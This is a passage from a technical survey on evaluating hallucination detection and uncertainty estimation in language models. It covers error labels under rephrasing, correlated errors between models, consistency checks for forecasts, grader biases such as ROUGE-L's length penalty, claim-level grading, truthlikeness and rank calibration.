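The last label, "confabulation", is confusing because Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 for errors that change with irrelevant details. The new meaning is almost the opposite, though both apply when a model keeps changing its answer and never gets it right.

| Behaviour when asked again | Arbitrary or repeated | "Confabulation" in the 2024 sense | Label under the rephrasing test |
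|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time | Repeated | No | Confabulation |
| Different wrong answers, never the right one | Arbitrary | Yes | Confabulation |
| Sometimes wrong, sometimes right | Arbitrary | Yes | Semantic illusion |

Kim and colleagues interpret a semantic illusion as a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it. They compare it with the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" although they know that it was Noah. But a right answer under one of many wordings can also be luck. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. For the typical question with this label, one model answered correctly under only 17% of the rewordings and the other under only 13%. Kim and colleagues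 acknowledge that testing more rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

A re-evaluation of 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When an instruction invited the model to say "I don't know", 64% were semantic illusions, 4% were confabulations and 32% were expressed uncertainty. Most of the confabulations disappeared because the models expressed uncertainty when given the option.

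Seven of the methods use some measure of uncertainty to detect hallucinations. Their average results were:

| Label | Hallucination score, no invitation | Missed, no invitation | Hallucination score, with invitation | Missed, with invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.61 | 23% | 0.57 | 31% |
| Semantic illusion | 0.43 | 36% | 0.42 | 36% |
| Confabulation | 0.54 | 34% | 0.42 | 50% |

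The methods most strongly flagged cases of expressed uncertainty, where a model is most willing to admit doubt. A method can therefore get a good overall score by finding errors that inviting the model to abstain would have exposed. The methods missed half of the confabulations that remained after this invitation. Scores varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.29, so the average doesn't describe each method. Methods that read a model's activations did better on confabulations than on semantic illusions, which fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that probes can detect some repeated errors.

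The labels also predicted which errors could be corrected. Without the invitation, these seven methods corrected 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. A search tool can also introduce inconsistency. Ganesh and colleagues found that paraphrases of a question often retrieved different documents, which turned some consistent errors into inconsistent ones.

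Kim and colleagues argue that only a confident error should count as a hallucination. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Most did not define hallucination that way, and only 23% distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Fifteen percent of the papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but most of these had never tested whether a different wording, instruction or sampling setting would fix the error.

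### Agreement between different models

When two companies' models give the same answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested for this tendency on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

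| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. This makes strong models less useful for checking one another. Part of the effect may come from mistakes in the answer key, since strong models tend to agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

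The 60% figure and the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found can both be right, because they have different denominators. Suppose model A gets 100 questions wrong, and model B gets 20 of these wrong too, with the same wrong answer as A on 12. Those 12 are 12% of A's errors but 60% of the cases where both models are wrong. Comparing a model with a second one can therefore expose most of the first one's errors, but the errors they share will look like confirmation. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error in every sample, which lowers their figure further.

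Other studies also found that models tend to choose the same wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, each with nine wrong options, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models and found that, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time. Chance would have produced 27% to 38%, given how often each model picked each option. Each pair had only 12 to 15 shared errors, and the result for Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant.

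Different models can make similar errors even without tempting multiple-choice options. In the study of Fermi estimates, two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Removing questions with suspected mistakes in the answer key made little difference.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

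p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose the two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both accept the same 9.8%, and with a correlation of 0.26, the same 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model's error rate falls to 15%, the overlap is 6.8%. Moderately improving the models' accuracy can therefore help more than moderately reducing the correlation between their errors.

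Gorbett and colleagues found this in practice with 15 open models from five families, using probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

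Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Averaging n votes that each have correlation ρ with every other vote is equivalent to averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so a correlation of about 0.44 would reduce nine votes to two.

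*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on 99.6% of questions. In this test, the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

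That 98.4% is an upper limit for any method that selects one of the models' answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that such a method's accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong. It also proves that this share can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs of models. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. The three are never all wrong together if the number of models in error is always zero or two, but they can all be wrong on a quarter of the questions if that number is always one or three. An evaluator therefore has to measure joint failures directly, which requires correctness labels.

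### Logically related questions

An evaluator can use logic to find some errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they share an error, because both have accepted whichever claim is false.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the check detects the contradiction. In the other 4, at least one model accepts only the false claim, and its verdict looks just like a correct one. The check therefore shows that the shared error rate is at least 6%, when it is actually 10%. In the experiments, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in models' outputs and 5% to 77% of those in the probes' verdicts. It finds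 fewer errors when a model contradicts itself less often, even if the model is wrong just as often.

Logical checks are especially attractive for forecasts, whose correctness labels don't exist yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for the probabilities of related events and tested the answers against ten rules of probability. They measured each violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. If a model gives an event the probability p and its opposite the probability q, the guaranteed profit is

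−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

This is zero when p + q = 1. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 it is 0.010, and for 0.89 and 0.01 it is 0.057. Both sums differ from 1 by 0.1, but the second result is larger because one of the probabilities is close to 0. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit was at least 0.01. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the check on opposites for more than half of the questions.

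They then tested whether models with more violations also made worse forecasts. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. A positive correlation in the table means that larger violations went with worse Brier scores.

| Check | Rule | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
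|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted forecasting skill well on both sets, while the negation check's correlations with skill had opposite signs on the two sets. The combined figures are weaker evidence than they look, because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and better at forecasting. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks combined. A second measure of violations, in standard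 deviations, gave higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The study included few models and excluded any that forecast worse than always saying 50%.

Making a model more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions that a bettor could exploit. The adjusted forecasts violated the targeted rules less, but they did not reliably do better on other rules or have better Brier scores. A forecaster that gives every event a probability of 50% would pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, but it would fail the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be one reason that the conditional check was the best guide to accuracy.

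## Deciding which answers count as correct

Most measures of truth-tracking compare a confidence score with a correctness label, so errors in the labels become errors in the measure. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence, and a grader mislabels a random 10% of its answers. The grader will count 86% of the answers as right, so the model will appear to have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 even though it is perfectly calibrated.

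Some tasks leave little room for such errors. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a sum has one answer. For free text, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider defining a correctness label an open problem. Even for short factual answers, the usual automatic graders make systematic mistakes.

### Matching strings, counting words and asking a model

The simplest grader checks whether the reply contains the reference answer. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) uses this method, ignoring capitalization, and warns that a short reference answer can match part of an unrelated word. If the question is which country has Muscat as its capital, "Romania" and "It certainly isn't Oman" would both count as right because they contain "oman". If the reference answer is "24", "twenty-four" would count as wrong.

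Word-overlap scores give partial credit. The most common, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. Precision P is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the reply, and recall R is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The score is 2PR/(P + R), and evaluators count a reply as right if it reaches a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5. Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give examples of how this fails:

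| Reference | Reply | ROUGE-L | Label at a cut-off of 0.3 | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | Wrong | Right |
| Relief (shown on a topographic map) | Elevation | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Right | Wrong |

If the reference is one word, a reply of n words that contains it once gets a ROUGE-L score of 2/(n + 1). At a cut-off of 0.3, every such reply longer than five words counts as wrong. ROUGE-L can thus understate the accuracy of a model that gives long answers. Mistral 7B got 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions right according to ROUGE-L, but 39.0% according to a language-model grader.

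A language-model grader is given the question, the reference and the reply, so it can recognise a paraphrase. But it also needs a rule for details that the reference doesn't mention. If the reference has to support every detail, the grader will reject the reply about *Pride and Prejudice*, because the reference is just "1813" and the reply also mentions Jane Austen.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. A human annotator labelled 900 answers from three small models, checking outside sources where necessary. Seven language models then graded the same answers under different instructions. One treated unsupported details as hallucinations, while another counted only contradictions and false details. The table shows results for Mistral 7B's 300 answers, of which the annotator judged 147 correct.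 Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the annotator, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Grader | Instruction | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Support from the reference | 144 | 0 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 40 | 17 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Support from the reference | 28 | 18 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 24 | 20 | 0.71 |
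| Llama 3 8B | Support from the reference | 65 | 43 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual correctness | 2 | 117 | 0.22 |

Under the first instruction, GPT-5.4 rejected nearly every answer, while Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have interpreted it more leniently. So even a strong grader can produce bad labels. The better instruction didn't help Llama 3 8B, which accepted most of the wrong answers. For comparison, two human annotators had a kappa of 0.81 on a subset of 300 answers.

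Evaluators also have to decide how to label refusals. *CHORD* (2026) has its grader separate abstentions from hallucinations before reducing the labels to two, so that the grader doesn't mistake an admission of uncertainty for a factual error. Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations. In one of their tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 924 of 4,150 questions, and these refusals made up more than a quarter of the answers labelled as hallucinations. A confidence score could do well on that test partly by detecting refusals.

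### Random errors and errors linked to length

Grading errors that have nothing to do with the confidence score pull AUROC towards 0.5. A formula by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1),

where a is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong.

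Model B got 70 of 100 questions right and has an AUROC of 0.857. If a grader mislabels a random tenth of its answers, it will label 66 as right, of which 3 are actually wrong, and 34 as wrong, of which 7 are actually right. The measured AUROC is then about 0.77. The same grader would lower the measured AUROC more for a more accurate model. If B were right 95% of the time with the same true AUROC, the measured value would be 0.61, because about two thirds of the answers labelled wrong would actually be right.

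Random grading errors shrink every confidence score's lead over chance by the same proportion, so the best score should still rank first if the test is large enough. Errors linked to the confidence score can change the ranking. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and gets half of each right. The grader marks 20 of the 25 correct long answers wrong and makes no other errors. One confidence score is high for short answers and low for long ones. Another ignores length and is high for 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones.

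| Confidence score | AUROC with correct labels | AUROC with the grader's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Depends only on length | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Depends on correctness, not length | 0.80 | 0.71 |

With the grader's labels, the useless score beats the useful one.

Santilli and colleagues found this effect in practice when they tested eight ways of measuring uncertainty on four models and four sets of questions. Changing only the grader changed how the methods ranked. Answer length did about as well as serious methods when the grader used word overlap or a numerical measure of similarity, but came last with language-model graders. The probability of a whole answer and ROUGE-L both penalise length, so their scores for long answers tend to agree for reasons unrelated to truth. Using only ROUGE-L's recall removes the length penalty, but a model could then pass by listing several possible answers.

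Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model graders, which agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers. But they had told the raters to compare each answer with the reference and not to use their own knowledge, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether a grader notices a false detail that the reference doesn't cover. They also warn against using one model both to grade answers and to produce the confidence scores, since its errors in the two roles may be linked.

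### How detectors fared with new labels

Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE-L labels with labels from GPT-4o mini for several hallucination detectors, which are uncertainty scores used to flag wrong answers. EigenScore, one of these, measures how much a model's internal activations vary between sampled answers. On NQ-Open, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, model grader | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, model grader |
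|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, adjusted for length | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

With ROUGE-L labels, counting the words in an answer beat all three detectors on both models. The largest drop, from 0.852 to 0.584, is 31%, but Janiak and colleagues report it as 45.9% because they divided by the lower figure. Averaged over three sets of questions, Llama's results for token probability and semantic entropy rose slightly with the new labels. Scores changed less between the two sets of labels when the models were shown five examples of brief answers. EigenScore's average for Llama fell from 0.761 to 0.746 with the examples, compared with 0.763 to 0.686 without them.

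The evidence that the model grader is more accurate than ROUGE-L comes from 200 answers labelled by people. The model grader agreed with the human labels far more often than ROUGE-L did. But the answers were chosen to focus on cases where the two graders disagreed, so the result doesn't show how accurate either is on ordinary answers.

A researcher who can choose the grader can make a method look better. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, counted how often each method came in the top three, first with an average over several language-model graders and then with whichever grader suited it best. The rate rose from 12.5% to 33% for semantic entropy, from 12.5% to 50% for the lowest token probability in the answer, and from 31% to 56% even for answer length. They propose computing AUROC separately with several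 graders and averaging the results. With one grader, the random variation reached a standard deviation of 0.04, and using four roughly halved it. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the graders share, such as a tendency to penalize extra details.

These tests have weaknesses besides their labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that a simple measure of text similarity could score almost perfectly on some benchmarks because of how they were built. When they controlled for this, most of the established detectors among the 22 they tested performed near chance. Only two probes trained on activations, one of them their own, consistently did better.

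Length can also be a real sign of error. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty scores on three older open models and four tasks. On one task, RAGTruth, response length was the best predictor of hallucination for Llama 2 13B, with an AUROC of 0.75. The hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. RAGTruth has human labels, so an automatic grader could not have caused this effect.

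Part of the reason may be that a single unsupported passage makes the whole response count as a hallucination. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, a response with 5 claims has a 23% chance of failing and one with 30 claims has a 79% chance. An all-or-nothing label for a long text therefore partly measures how much the model wrote.

### Grading a text claim by claim

An evaluator can avoid this by splitting a text into separate claims and grading each one. In LongWiki, another of the four tasks, a language model splits the text and then checks each claim against Wikipedia passages. Precision is the share of claims that the passages support.

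A model can raise its precision by writing less. To counter this, LongWiki also computes a recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a quota K, up to a maximum of 1. The final score, F1@K, combines precision and recall in the same way as ROUGE-L. Agnimo and colleagues set K to 32. Here is how three imaginary biographies of the same person would score:

| Biography | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1 with K = 32 | F1 with K = 8 |
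|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full account | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Safest facts only | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| One fact | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The quota, K, determines whether the full account scores higher than the cautious one. It also penalises complete answers to questions that need only a few facts. With K = 32, an answer with five true claims and no false ones scores 0.27.

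Some errors disappear when a grader splits a text into separate claims. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the one in Chemistry in 1911. The sentence "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911, for physics" is false, but a grader may split it into "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911" and "Curie won a Nobel Prize for physics", which are both true. Splitting can also count one error several times when claims depend on one another. If a biography gives the wrong birth year and the person's age at five events, calculated from that year, one mistake produces six false claims.

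Precision doesn't measure what a text leaves out. A description of a drug can be true in every sentence and still omit a dangerous interaction. The quota doesn't solve this, because it counts any true claim, whether or not a reader needs it. Precision also gives every claim equal weight. If 19 claims about a drug's history are true and the one about its dose is false, precision is 95%.

The result also depends on how the text is split into claims. "She was born in Warsaw in 1868" may count as one claim or two, so if only the year is wrong, precision is 0 with one claim and one half with two. Valjakka and colleagues point out that splitting a text doesn't settle whether a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts should count as an error.

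### Closeness to the truth

A single claim can also be nearly right. If the answer is 24 episodes, "23" and "2,300" are both wrong, but 23 is much closer. An evaluator could give partial credit for closeness if there were a good way to measure it.

Philosophers call closeness to the truth verisimilitude or truthlikeness. Karl Popper wanted to explain how science can progress from one false theory to a better one. In 1963 he proposed that a theory is closer to the truth than a rival if it has all the rival's true consequences and no false consequences that the rival lacks, and does better on at least one count. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. This is partly because a false theory that implies a falsehood f and gains a new truth t also gains a new falsehood, "f and t".

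Another approach is to count how many basic facts a description gets wrong. Miller objected that the count depends on which facts we treat as basic. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecast is "cold, rainy and windy", with one error, and another is "cold, dry and still", with three. Now call the weather Minnesotan if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is hot and windy or cold and still. The two vocabularies carry the same information, because anyone who knows whether the weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is hot, rainy and windy. But in the new vocabulary, the first forecast has three errors and the second has one.

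| | In ordinary terms | Errors | In the new terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | Hot, rainy, windy | | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | |
| First forecast | Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Second forecast | Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Ordinary descriptions can conflict about which answer is closer, so preferring a natural term like "rainy" to "Minnesotan" doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the right answer is 1 January 2000. "31 December 1999" is only one day off, but its day, month and year are all wrong. "1 January 1990" gets only the year wrong, but it is 3,652 days off. Someone planning a journey would probably count days, while someone searching an archive sorted by year might care only about the year. For a legal deadline, a date one day late may be as bad as one ten years late. An evaluator who gives credit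 for near misses therefore has to choose a distance that suits the use, and should do so before seeing the results.

Vague answers also complicate grading. If the right answer is 1 October 1998 and a grader gives "1998" full credit, a model can avoid errors by being vague.

### Rank calibration

When labels can take any value from 0 to 1, a confidence score is no longer just the probability of being right. The squared error (q − y)², where q is the confidence and y is the label, is still a proper score, but its expected value is lowest when q equals the label the forecaster expects on average. The best confidence is therefore 0.5 both for an answer that is certainly half true and for one that is equally likely to be wholly true or wholly false.

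AUROC needs two classes, so evaluators often turn quality scores back into labels with a cut-off. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, graded GPT-3.5's answers to TriviaQA with ROUGE-L and found that the ranking of uncertainty measures depended on the cut-off. The probability of the whole answer seemed worse than other measures when the cut-off was below 0.2, but it was the best when the cut-off was above 0.8.

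They propose rank calibration, which requires only that more confident answers be better on average. Let r(c) be the average quality of answers with confidence c. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is

RCE = E | P(r(C′) ≥ r(C)) − P(C′ ≥ C) |,

where C and C′ are the confidence scores of two answers drawn independently. The first probability gives an answer's rank by expected quality, and the second gives its rank by confidence. In practice, an evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into equal groups and compares each group's two ranks. With four groups, the calculation might look like this:

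| Group, by confidence | Average quality | Share of other groups at least as confident | Share of other groups at least as good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Third | 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lowest | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The RCE is the average gap, 1/6 or about 0.17. The calculation doesn't require answers to be split into right and wrong, or confidence scores to lie between 0 and 1, so it also works for semantic entropy with its sign reversed.

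When answers are labeled right or wrong, Huang and colleagues prove that a rank-calibrated score can be made fully calibrated by changing its numbers without changing their order. Model B, for example, has an RCE of 0 because its 99% answers are right more often than its 80% answers, and recalibration also brings its ECE to 0. Otherwise, RCE and ECE are largely independent. Huang and colleagues show that a confidence score can have any combination of the two between 0 and 0.5.

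A model can have a low RCE even if its confidence is little help in finding errors. If the more confident half of a model's answers is right 71% of the time and the other half 69%, the RCE for the two groups is 0, but the AUROC is only 0.51. Model A, which gives every answer the same confidence, also has an RCE of 0 under the exact definition. The estimate from groups would be about 0.5, because the groups have the same confidence but their accuracy differs by chance.

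Agnimo and colleagues used rank calibration for LongWiki because F1@32 is a continuous score. For AUROC, they counted a response as an error if its F1@32 was below 0.5. They also had a second language model grade the claims. It was more lenient but ranked the responses similarly, so the comparison between uncertainty scores hardly changed.

The study ranked uncertainty scores by AUROC, and the rankings differed far more between tasks than between models. It compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau was 0.71 between different models on LongWiki, but only 0.09 to 0.13 between different tasks with the same model. Since each task has its own kind of question as well as its own definition of a good answer, the study can't show how much of the difference comes from the definition.

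Rank calibration removes the cut-off but still depends on the grader. Semantic entropy's rank-calibration error on Llama 2's answers to SQuAD was 0.10 when Huang and colleagues graded the answers by similarity of meaning. When they used word-matching scores instead, it was 0.21 with ROUGE-L and 0.27 with METEOR.
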